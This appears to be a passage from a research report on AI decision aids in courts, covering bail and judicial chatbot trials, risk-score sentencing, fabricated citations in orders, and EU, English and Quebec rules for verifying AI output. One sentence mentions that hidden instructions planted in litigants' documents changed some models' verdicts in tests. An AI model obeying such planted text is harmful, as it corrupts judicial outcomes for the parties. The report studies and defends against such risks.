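No published trial appears to have randomly varied the explanations sitting judges receive with an AI recommendation and measured whether their decisions became more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review discusses no such trial, but it mainly covers English-language research on risk assessment from 2010 to 2025, so it could have missed a trial of another kind of tool. Field trials with judges have tested the effect of providing a score or an AI assistant, but not of varying the explanations. The parole experiment by Daish and colleagues used lay participants rather than judges.

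Some of the UK judges wanted an experiment, and one proposed giving AI to a random half of judges and comparing how often each group's decisions were appealed. Another objected, "You'd have to have 500 years to generate enough data." That is an exaggeration, but a trial would need a lot of data. If higher courts overturned 2% of decisions and AI lowered that to 1.5%, a trial would need about 11,000 decisions in each group to detect the difference reliably.

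A trial using mock files with planted errors would need far fewer judges. If each group needs roughly 150 wrong recommendations, as in the calculation for the Default Assistant, 40 judges per group would be enough, with each judge reviewing four wrong recommendations among a larger number of correct ones. Comparing two explanations would then take about 80 judges, or somewhat more to allow for differences between individuals. Rachlinski and colleagues recruited over 600 judges for hypothetical cases, so a trial of this size is feasible.

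## Evidence from courts that have used AI

Courts in Wisconsin and Pakistan have taken part in large randomized trials of AI tools in real judicial work. In both places, the comparison group worked without the tool, so any effect of the explanations cannot be separated from the effect of everything else the tool provided.

### Bail hearings in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner sees people soon after their arrest and chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment for release. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly selected half of these hearings to include the Public Safety Assessment's scores and the county's recommendation (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). The prosecution and defense also saw this information, so the trial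 measured the effect of having it in the courtroom, including any arguments the lawyers made about it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The software calculated a recommendation in every case, even when nobody in the courtroom saw it. The counts are in an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

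| Recommendation and decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended and given | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail recommended and imposed | 149 | 173 |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail imposed | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 195 | 162 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Showing the recommendation raised agreement with it by only about 6 percentage points. Decisions matched it about three-quarters of the time when it was shown and 70% of the time when nobody had seen it. A court that kept records only of hearings with the recommendation would have just the first figure, so it couldn't measure this effect.

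### Counting mistakes that nobody can observe

In this analysis, cash bail is the correct decision for someone who would be arrested again after release on a signature bond, and a signature bond is correct for everyone else. The correct decision is unknown for people given cash bail, because nobody knows whether they would have been arrested again on a signature bond (the selective label problem).

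Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people, and 750 in each half would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The researchers don't know the number 750, but they know it should be about the same in both halves. They can also count the people who received a signature bond and were not arrested again. If there are 560 of these without the recommendation and 580 with it, needless cash bail has fallen from 190 people to 170. If the unknown number were 800, it would have fallen from 240 to 220. The difference is 20 either way:

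change in needless cash bail = −(change in signature bonds without a new arrest)

The researchers can therefore measure how the recommendation changes the number of mistakes without knowing the total. They found no statistically significant change in mistakes overall or in either type, needless cash bail and signature bonds followed by an arrest. The result was the same for men and women, and for white and non-white defendants. The 2024 version reports similar results for missed court dates and violent arrests. Commissioners' decisions moved closer to the recommendation, but the commissioners did not get measurably better at predicting who would be arrested again.

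No group in the trial had its bail set by the software alone, so that comparison is less certain. When the software recommended a signature bond and the commissioner imposed cash bail, nobody could observe whether the software was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the software could have had, given the data. They could still establish that following it automatically would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioners' own decisions.

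Whether the software would have been worse overall than the commissioners depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. For new arrests, the commissioners were clearly better only if one needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as one signature bond followed by an arrest. The threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for arrests for violent crimes. If the two mistakes count equally, the commissioners were clearly better only for violent crimes. The software alone was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

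The researchers also gave Llama 3, a language model much weaker than today's best, the facts used by the Public Safety Assessment and asked it for a decision followed by a detailed explanation. It too would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the commissioners did. No commissioner saw its explanations, so the exercise measured only its decisions.

### Why did the scores make so little difference?

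In their final report, Griffin and colleagues found larger shifts for some defendants. Among those with a score of 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, the share given a signature bond fell from 58% to 45% when the scores were available. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in cash bail of $500 or less. Across the whole trial, however, 28% of defendants were arrested again when the scores were available and 27% when they weren't. Missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

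The report offers two tentative explanations. The scores may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low risk scores for missing court missed it at similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect on behavior, since the researchers estimate that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants.

If that estimate is right, better bail decisions could have reduced arrests only slightly. Suppose the recommendation changed the decision in 6% of cases and 5% of those defendants behaved differently as a result. That is about 3 cases per 1,000, far too few for a trial of this size to detect.

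But the test of mistakes doesn't require bail to change anyone's behavior. It measures whether commissioners became better at separating people who would be arrested again from people who wouldn't, and they didn't measurably improve at that either. This suggests that the first explanation is right and the scores contained little that commissioners could use. Explaining a score can't add predictive information that the score lacks. Explaining scores this weak could have helped mainly by showing commissioners when to disregard them.

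Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for a rule about when to show the recommendation. The best rule they found would show it only for defendants with high scores and a flag for violence, which would reduce mistakes by about 1 percentage point.

### When earlier hearings affect later ones

The Dane County design assumes that seeing the scores in one hearing doesn't affect what a commissioner does in the next. If a commissioner learned from the scores that a pending charge matters more than expected, and applied that lesson in hearings without scores, decisions would improve in both halves of the trial and the comparison would understate the benefit. If the commissioner instead came to depend on the scores and did worse without them, the comparison would overstate the benefit.

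Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, examine this problem, mainly with medicine in mind. They separate the effect of seeing a tool's advice for the first time from the effect of having grown used to it:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

For example, advice might raise a judge's accuracy by 6 points at first. If the judge gradually stops checking the advice and accuracy falls by 8 points, the overall effect is a loss of 2 points, but a trial that ended after the first week would show a gain. Another measure, the skilling effect, compares the performance of someone who has used the tool and then lost it with that of someone who never had it.

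They propose measuring all of these by giving some people the tool throughout, giving others no access, and having the rest start or stop at staggered dates. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with changes in behavior over time. An earlier analysis of the Dane County data found no carryover between hearings, but its test may have been too weak to detect any. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their data to first arrests to make carryover less likely. This keeps a commissioner from remembering a defendant's score from an earlier arrest, but the commissioner could still learn general lessons from other people's scores.

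### A research and drafting assistant in Pakistan

The Pakistani trial tested a different kind of tool, a chatbot for trial judges called JudgeGPT. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) built it with the country's judiciary, using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 court opinions and statutes and gives the ten best-matching passages to the model. The answer has footnotes that open those passages, which makes it a cited-evidence explanation.

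The team randomly assigned 1,559 volunteer judges from 118 district courts to three groups. These judges made up about half of Pakistan's trial judiciary.

| | JudgeGPT with targeted training | JudgeGPT with general training | General training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Course | Six evening classes on using JudgeGPT in court work | Technology and law | Technology and law |
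| Extra logins per judge | 56 | 10 | comparison group |
| Extra prompts per judge | 212 | 25 | comparison group |

The design can separate the effect of training from the effect of access. But because every judge with access had the same footnotes, it cannot separate the effect of the citations in them from the effect of the answers.

### Where the 6.3% comes from

The main result is that courts resolved more cases. Official records count resolved cases by district rather than by judge, so the team compared districts by the share of their judges who received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. A district at the median share, about 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no such judges, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

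The case records end in December 2024, but the two smaller groups didn't begin their courses until February 2025. The 6.3% is therefore based on how districts' caseloads changed in a single year, not on a comparison of the three groups in the table. Volunteers were trained in random order, but the share of a district's judges who were trained first presumably also depended on how many had volunteered. Mehmood and colleagues partly address this by comparing each district with its own past, and they found only small differences in trend before the trial.

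The size of the effect is also somewhat suspicious. If a fifth of the judges produced a 6.3% increase for the whole district, each would have had to resolve about 32% more cases. The average participant decided 115 cases a month before the trial, so that would be about eight extra cases a week. But judges with targeted training sent only about five prompts a week over their first 40 weeks.

The estimate is probably too high, unless one prompt might produce a template that a judge reuses many times or colleagues without access might also have benefited. The team's survey found no sign that those colleagues benefited. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, since the direction stayed the same in several statistical checks.

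### Were the extra decisions correct?

A 20-percentage-point increase in a district's share of trained judges was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a drop of less than 1%. This result was no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes at once, so it is safest to conclude only that appeals didn't noticeably rise.

That is useful to know, because rushed decisions might have provoked more appeals. But an appeal shows only that someone objected, and people may accept a wrong decision because they can't afford to fight it. A well-written judgment might also persuade the losing side not to appeal even when it is mistaken, just as a persuasive explanation might lead a judge to accept a mistaken recommendation. These appeals went to other judges within the trial courts. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence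 of error, but they may take years to appear.

The team also compared judgments that participants had written before and after the trial. A GPT model compared each judge's two judgments, without being told which was newer, and chose the better one on clarity, facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. It chose the later judgment about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% for the comparison group. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated a sample agreed with the model 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

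Those checks make it less likely that the model simply favored AI-assisted prose, but they don't establish that the judgments reached the right results. Nobody had the evidence from each case or an independent answer to compare them with. The judges had also submitted the texts as part of a course.

### What training changed

Targeted training changed both how often judges asked JudgeGPT for help and what they asked for. Judges with targeted training used it more for improving text and summarizing, and less for open-ended legal questions, than judges who had JudgeGPT and only the general course. The course had warned that such questions often produce invented answers.

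This shift makes sense if the effort of checking matters. A judge who asks for a clearer version of a paragraph can compare it with the original in a minute. Checking an answer about when a court may extend a filing deadline requires reading the law, and the footnotes help with only part of that work.

Judges still used the tool for some work close to the decision. In about a fifth of all prompts, they asked it to assess the right outcome, supply reasoning or write an order with little input from them. In another fifth, the judge had apparently already decided and wanted help with the text, as in the Shenzhen court. Most of the rest were requests for explanations of law or procedure.

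The course also taught judges to check answers against the sources. The platform recorded logins and conversations, but not whether judges opened the footnotes. Mehmood and colleagues did not plant errors in the answers, so the trial did not measure how often judges caught errors.

### Two readings of Virginia's sentencing records

Virginia introduced risk scores for nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s, partly to send low-risk people to alternatives to jail or prison, such as probation. Two research teams have drawn quite different conclusions from the state's records.

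*AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), a Tulane University press release, gives the more favorable account. It describes research led by Yi-Jen Ho on more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. An AI recommendation for an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed such a recommendation, compared with about 26% when the judge incarcerated them anyway. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

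The comparison of 14% with 26% doesn't support the claim about reoffending. Judges chose whom to incarcerate, and they may have chosen people who looked more dangerous for reasons the score didn't include. Those people might have reoffended more often whatever sentence they received. If so, the figures would be evidence that some overrides were well judged.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) used methods that better address this problem. They first compared people just on either side of the cutoff for being recommended for an alternative to incarceration. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendations clearly influenced judges, although fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

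The researchers then compared offenders covered by the policy with those it didn't cover, before and after it began. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders didn't fall, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending declined. These results are consistent with Ho's finding about low-risk offenders, since that group can benefit even if the total doesn't change. The version published in 2024 also reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

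One reason is that judges and prosecutors disagreed with how the score used age. Young people reoffend more, so they score higher, but courts traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Following every recommendation would have raised the incarceration rate of young defendants by about 15 percentage points relative to older ones. The actual increase was about 4 points. The judges may have understood the risk and still thought that a 19-year-old deserved less punishment. An explanation showing that age had raised the score would identify this disagreement for the judge but wouldn't settle it.

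The two accounts also differ on race. According to Tulane University, judges were more likely to reject a recommended alternative when the low-risk offender was Black, and Black offenders received jail terms averaging a month longer than those of similar white offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the policy widened racial disparities statewide, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. But disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores.

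Virginia used a separate instrument for sex offenders. Its recommendations could only lengthen sentences, yet sentences fell on average. In interviews, many judges said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who wouldn't have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. If so, even a recommendation that gives judges no new information about the defendant can make them more willing to take a decision.

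### Modest effects, and judges who ignore the scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The main exception is a meta-analysis they cite, by Viljoen and others (2019), in which the tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a small reduction, but if half of defendants would otherwise be incarcerated, it would lower the rate from 50% to about 39%. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the 22 studies behind the figure had a serious risk of bias.

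Some judges barely use the tools. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other criminal justice officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing instrument. In Virginia, judges appeared to use risk scores less over time. As judges get used to tools like these, they may neglect them rather than develop automation bias. But their response to risk scores is a poor guide to how they will treat a language model that writes fluent drafts, because they would lose time by ignoring it.

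Overriding an algorithm can improve some judges' decisions and worsen others'. Angelova and others, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, studied 62 bail judges who often overrode an algorithm and found that some outperformed it. Both the better and the weaker judges used information that the algorithm lacked. The better judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict misconduct.

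None of these observational studies compared explained recommendations with unexplained ones. The closest comparison comes from Kentucky, where judges already had risk predictions when the state added recommendations based on them. The recommendations affected bail decisions separately from the predictions, but the study did not compare different reasons for the same recommendation.

### Invented authorities in court orders

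Court orders containing false citations show where those errors came from and who noticed them. They can't show how often judges miss AI errors, because the public learns only of errors that someone caught.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge relied on two nonexistent cases in an order refusing to reopen a divorce. The Georgia Court of Appeals found that the husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order. When the wife pointed out the false cases on appeal, the lawyer responded with a brief that cited more of them. The appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected generative AI but did not establish which tool, if any, had produced the citations.

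In two federal cases that year, the errors came from the judge's own staff. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a defense lawyer reported misstated rulings and quotations that didn't appear in the cited cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order blocking a state law on diversity programs after the state's lawyers pointed out that it named the wrong parties and misquoted the law. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley in October 2025, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before their chambers' usual review.

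| | Who introduced the errors | Who reported them |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia divorce | The husband's lawyer, apparently | The wife, on appeal |
| New Jersey securities case | An intern working for the judge | A defense lawyer |
| Mississippi injunction case | The judge's law clerk | The state's lawyers |

Anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute or two that a cited case doesn't exist, yet these errors reached signed orders. In all three cases, the opposing side found the errors after the judge had ruled. Uncontested work, such as the Los Angeles debt cases, usually has no opposing side to find them.

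## What a judge needs to verify an AI recommendation

An intern and a law clerk put the errors into the two federal judges' drafts, but the judges had to answer for them. Judges must also answer for errors that come from a software recommendation. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary announced updated guidance for England and Wales in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). In that announcement, Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, stressed judges' "personal responsibility" for all material produced in their name. A judge therefore has to verify a recommendation by checking it against the file and the law. Finding the software's reasons plausible is not enough, because wrong recommendations can come with plausible reasons too.

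### What the law expects of the judge

In Europe, judges' duty to give reasons comes from the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Judges have to answer the arguments that could change the outcome, but the duty doesn't require their answers to be correct. A fluent AI draft could therefore satisfy the duty even if it relied on a factual error, such as the wrong date for a payment.

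A fair trial also gives each party a chance to see and comment on the material the court relies on. A judge who asks a chatbot about a lender's billing practices and believes the answer has used material that the parties had no chance to contest.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a layperson must be able to understand this information and use it to contest the result, so handing over an algorithm isn't enough. But the right rarely covers legal decision support, because a judge makes the final decision. It might apply if the judge's review were a mere formality.

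The EU's AI Act regulates assistance to judges more directly. Its high-risk category includes AI that helps courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, but not purely administrative uses such as removing names from judgments. Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the duties will apply to the group that includes court tools from December 2, 2027.

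| Provision | What it requires | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Information about the logic of a fully automated decision | Yes, but rarely to a decision that a judge makes |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Yes, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure of AI-written text published to inform the public | Yes, with an exception if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |
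| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Instructions for interpreting the output, and oversight by competent people | No, from December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for the person affected | Unclear |

Article 86 would matter most to litigants because it entitles a person to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that duties the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, so litigants may be unable to use it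 until December 2027.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), and override its output. But the article doesn't set a minimum rate at which they must detect errors, so a court might comply by offering training and a "reject" button even if its reviewers accepted most wrong recommendations.

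In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) warns that such guarantees will stay largely formal unless people have effective ways to scrutinize the output. The article uses the withdrawn New Jersey opinion as an example. A defense lawyer reported the errors in that opinion, though the article credits the judge with detecting them. The lawyer's role makes the example stronger evidence for the warning.

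### England and Quebec draw the line differently

The AI Act doesn't bind courts in England or Canada, where judges have written their own guidance. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on October 9, 2026, supports adopting AI with safeguards. Judges remain accountable for every AI output used in their work and must have "reviewed, verified and approved" it (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). They may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion (Scottish Legal News, *England*).

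Quebec's courts adopted stricter guidelines in August after a Quebec decision cited nonexistent cases, raising suspicions of AI use, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* sets out the common rules for four levels of court. The rules are formally recommendations, but some of the wording is absolute. AI "must not be used" to determine the legal outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or formulate the reasons for a decision.

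In a debt claim in England, an approved tool could build a chronology of payments from the file, and the judge would verify it. Quebec's guidelines would allow software to find a date in a specified document, but not to conclude that the claim was filed in time. Even the search might be prohibited, because the guidelines exclude confidential or identifiable data and Quebec's courts have no approved tool of their own.

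The Quebec guidelines distinguish descriptive selection, which reports what a document contains, from normative selection, which decides what is relevant or credible and is reserved for judges. The distinction is easy to apply to a ledger line marked "payment," but if the line is marked "adjustment," someone has to decide whether it counts as a payment before software can report the date of the last payment. Summaries raise the same problem because leaving things out requires deciding what is relevant.

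Quebec's guidelines are more detailed on verification and require the judge to go back to the recording, transcript, source document or original decision, as appropriate. They also warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions to the software, like the fake registry note that changed some models' verdicts in tests. They acknowledge that full checking can cancel out the time the software saves.

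Quebec's judicial AI guidelines list permitted as well as prohibited uses and include an optional eight-step self-assessment. The lawyer Dmitry Shniger is therefore a little unfair when he criticises them for listing prohibitions without teaching proper use, as reported in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026). But neither court system's guidance includes a worked example of a check. The English pilots tested how much human checking AI tools need, which could help fill that gap. *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (Vernier, 2026) reports that Canada's federal judicial council has since sorted AI uses into permitted, limited and prohibited ones.

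### Is the debt claim in time?

Suppose the software reports, "Satisfied. The creditor sued within four years of the last payment." The creditor sued on March 1, 2024. As before, the complaint dates the last payment to December 4, 2022, but an account statement in the file dates it to December 4, 2019.

The judge first needs the current rule. Section 337 of California's Code of Civil Procedure gives creditors four years to sue on a written contract, but California paused the time limits on most civil claims for 178 days during the pandemic, from April 6 to October 1, 2020. The suit looks late if the judge counts four years from the statement's date without accounting for the pause.

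| Date of last payment | Last day to sue, four years only | Last day to sue, with the pause |
|---|---|---|
| December 4, 2022 | December 4, 2026 | December 4, 2026 |
| December 4, 2019 | December 4, 2023 | May 30, 2024 |

With the pause, the March suit is in time whichever payment date is right. A judge who relied on the four-year period alone would wrongly reject the claim if the statement was correct. The pause is in a separate emergency rule, so neither the debtor's file nor a link to section 337 would reveal it. The tool therefore has to show every rule it applied and when someone last checked that the rules were current. This matters even more for tools without web access, which can apply a change in the law only after someone has loaded it.

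Now suppose the creditor had sued on July 1, 2024. The claim would be in time if the debtor last paid in 2022 and late if the debtor last paid in 2019, even with the pause. The judge would then need the following:

| What the judge needs | In this file | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The current rule and its source | Four years, plus the 178-day pause | An outdated period or a missed pause |
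| The exact passage on the last payment | A sentence in the complaint and a line in the statement | An invented or misread date, or an allegation treated as proof |
| The filing date | The court's stamp, July 1, 2024 | Use of the date on which the lawyer signed |
| The calculation | December 4, 2019 + 4 years + 178 days = May 30, 2024 | Bad arithmetic, or a pause added to a debt that arose after it |
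| Conflicting documents | The complaint and the statement disagree | A recommendation that used only the helpful date |
| What the software searched | The model read 10 of 55 pages | A relevant page that never reached the model |
| What the software couldn't read | Two blurred pages | Missing evidence mistaken for an absence of evidence |

### How a real citation can mislead

A citation can be accurate and still fail to support the finding. The cited line in the statement might belong to a different account held by the same debtor, which the reader would notice only by comparing account numbers. Or the cited document might be a summary that the debt buyer prepared for the lawsuit, with no bank record to support it.

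A citation can also leave out the lines that follow it. Suppose another page shows a payment of $50 on December 4, 2022, and the next line shows that the bank returned it two days later. A citation to the first line would quote the file exactly and link to the right page, but it would omit the fact that the creditor never received the money. Showing a few lines on either side would reveal the returned payment and add little reading. The judge would still have to decide whether a returned payment affects the time limit.

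A citation can't prove that nothing else in the file contradicts it, so the judge also needs to know what the software searched and what it couldn't read. Suppose 5% of files contain a document that contradicts the complaint's date, and the software finds that document 90% of the time if it can read it. When the software reports no conflict, about 1 file in 190 still has one. If a fifth of the contradictory documents are unreadable scans, the figure rises to about 1 in 70. If the software lists the two blurred pages in a 55-page file, the judge can read those two instead of the whole file.

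In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, Schwartz (2026), a California judge, similarly wants courts to see what a tool reviewed, what rule it applied and why it flagged an issue or failed to flag one, with links to the record. The failures to flag matter most here because a reviewer is less likely to look for a problem the tool hasn't raised. Schwartz also warns that a tool used across a court can repeat a mistake far more consistently than a single judge would.

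These checks have to fit into the time available. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on a case with seven requirements, or about 34 seconds per requirement. That is probably enough to read two marked passages and a date calculation, but not to investigate a conflict. The software should put conflicts and unreadable pages first, and the court should allow more time for those files. If one file in ten takes ten minutes, the other nine can take about 3 minutes and 20 seconds each without raising the four-minute average.

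### Checking a risk score

American courts faced an early version of this problem in *State v. Loomis*. A Wisconsin judge had a COMPAS risk report when sentencing Eric Loomis, who objected that trade secrecy kept him from learning how the formula weighed the facts. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that courts could consider such reports but could not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It noted that Loomis could check the facts that went into the score. It also required written warnings, including that the formula was secret and that studies had questioned its treatment of minority defendants.

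The decision is now mainly of historical interest. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, has a public formula, but the judge still has several things to check.

A judge first needs the inputs. The 21-year-old in the earlier example scored 4 for missing court and 5 for a new arrest. Suppose the missed hearing on his record belongs to another man with the same name. Removing it lowers his raw points from 4 to 2 for missing court and from 7 to 6 for a new arrest. His scores then fall to 3 and 4, which may move him to a less restrictive recommendation. Either the defendant or a docket entry with a date of birth could reveal the mistake in seconds.

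The judge also needs to know how often the score is wrong for comparable people. In the two New Mexico districts, for example, nearly half of the released defendants with the highest risk score for missing court still appeared.

Choosing comparable defendants is hard. Suppose the county has released 40 people aged 22 or younger with this defendant's scores, and 30 of them appeared in court. That is 75%, but with so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. Including older defendants would make the estimate more precise, but the group would resemble him less. Either way, the estimate would leave out people whom judges detained.

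Error rates can also point in different directions. Suppose two groups of 100 released people receive either a high or a low score:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, missed court | 20 | 10 |
| High score, appeared | 20 | 10 |
| Low score, missed court | 6 | 8 |
| Low score, appeared | 54 | 72 |
| Share of people with high scores who missed court | 50% | 50% |
| Share of people who appeared despite a high score, among all who appeared | 27% | 12% |

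In both groups, people with a high score have a 50% chance of missing court. Yet among people who did appear, 27% of group A had received a high score, compared with 12% of the other group. A judge can use the 50% figure to estimate one defendant's risk, while a court can compare the 27% and 12% figures to see which group bears more of the mistakes. A vendor can make the same tool look fair or unfair by reporting only one of these measures.

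Finally, the judge needs to know what the score leaves out. The formula gives a missed hearing the same points whether the defendant ignored the notice or was in the hospital. It also leaves out a new job or a relative who has promised to drive the defendant to court. A short list of these omissions would remind the judge what to ask at the hearing. The list would also have to warn against counting a fact twice, since a judge who raises the risk estimate because the defendant is young may not realize that the score already includes age.

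### Why can't a quotation verify a prediction?

A judge can use a quotation to verify a fact about the past, but not a prediction, because the predicted event hasn't happened yet and the judge's decision will affect it. For example, a defendant may appear in court because the judge ordered text message reminders.

Even knowing whether one person appeared in court doesn't show whether the prediction was right. If a tool estimates a 60% chance that someone will appear and the person doesn't, the estimate may still have been sound. To test it, someone has to follow many people with the same estimate and check whether about 60% of them appear. A judge can't do that at a bail hearing, so the court has to do it beforehand and give the judge the result, while the judge concentrates on the facts of the case.

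### Deciding first, sampling and giving the parties access

Judges can use the optional checklist attached to the Quebec guidelines to check whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. The apartment-price experiments give this order some support, because people who made their own estimates first were better at correcting the model's unusual errors. But nobody appears to have tested it with judges in a working court.

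Judges who decide a case before seeing the AI's answer lose most of the time it could save them. The Default Assistant saved law students about a minute and a half per debt case. Across 30,000 cases a year, that would be 750 hours lost, before counting the time spent comparing answers. A court could limit the practice to decisions with serious consequences, such as detention. The AI should also produce its answer without seeing the judge's, unlike the model in Shenzhen.

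A cheaper safeguard is to review a random sample of cases in full, with reviewers who haven't seen the AI's recommendation. The audit of Los Angeles debt cases shows that this can uncover serious defects. At the 14 minutes per case that the trained students needed, reviewing 300 cases would take 70 hours. If the tool misreads a kind of document that appears in 2% of cases, the chance that a sample of 300 includes none of them is only 0.2%:

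(1 − 0.02)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

But if the document appears in only 0.2% of cases, or 60 a year, the sample would miss it 55% of the time. Reviewing extra files with blurred scans or conflicting dates would help. Sampling mostly protects future litigants, though, because a debtor whose file wasn't in the sample gains nothing unless the court traces the error to past cases and reopens those judgments.

The parties should have access because they know the facts and have a reason to object. In all three orders with false citations described earlier, the other side found the errors. For a risk score, the defendant could get a one-page printout of the inputs before the hearing. This would require little beyond the minutes needed to resolve a dispute. Checking more complex tools would take more time, and perhaps an expert whom a poor defendant can't afford.

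In debt cases, access would help far less, because so few defendants respond. Sending debtors a plain notice with the claimed payment date might prompt more of them to respond, but that would need testing.

### Should criminal courts use only models that people can read?

In *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*, Porębski sorts AI models into three groups and proposes different rules for different branches of law. The first group contains inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to trace how they reached a result. The second contains opaque models with explanations added afterward by methods such as SHAP or LIME. The third contains opaque models with no adequate explanation, which Porębski would exclude from judging. Criminal courts would use only inherently interpretable models, while civil courts could have more flexibility.

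The argument rests on the purpose of criminal law, which lets the state imprison people and so must also protect them from abuse of that power. Accuracy and the rights of the defense therefore matter more than speed. An added explanation only approximates what the model did, which leaves doubts about the result in a particular case, and criminal courts resolve lasting doubts in the defendant's favor. Porębski suggests that an opaque tool could in theory lead to an acquittal if the defense showed that doubts about it were reasonable. Civil cases are usually about money, so efficiency matters more in them.

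A court still has to test a formula's accuracy separately, even when the formula is readable. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting its most obvious error. In Bernalillo County, the points for age were visible but predicted almost nothing.

The division between criminal and civil law is also only a rough guide to how strict the rule should be. Proof beyond reasonable doubt applies to guilt, but most risk scores concern bail or sentencing. Civil courts decide evictions and child custody, which can matter more to a family than a small criminal fine. Porębski accepts that requirements should follow the needs of each field, so the rule could be made stricter for eviction and custody cases.

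Whether a judge needs a readable formula may depend on the kind of claim the AI makes. A judge can check a reported fact against the case file even if the model is opaque, so a readable formula is most valuable for predictions. Requiring one for predictions may sacrifice little accuracy, since simple formulas often predict about as well as complex ones when the inputs are a few well-chosen facts. Where a complex model is clearly more accurate, banning it would keep some defendants in jail because of the simpler model's mistakes.

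### When an explanation persuades the losing side

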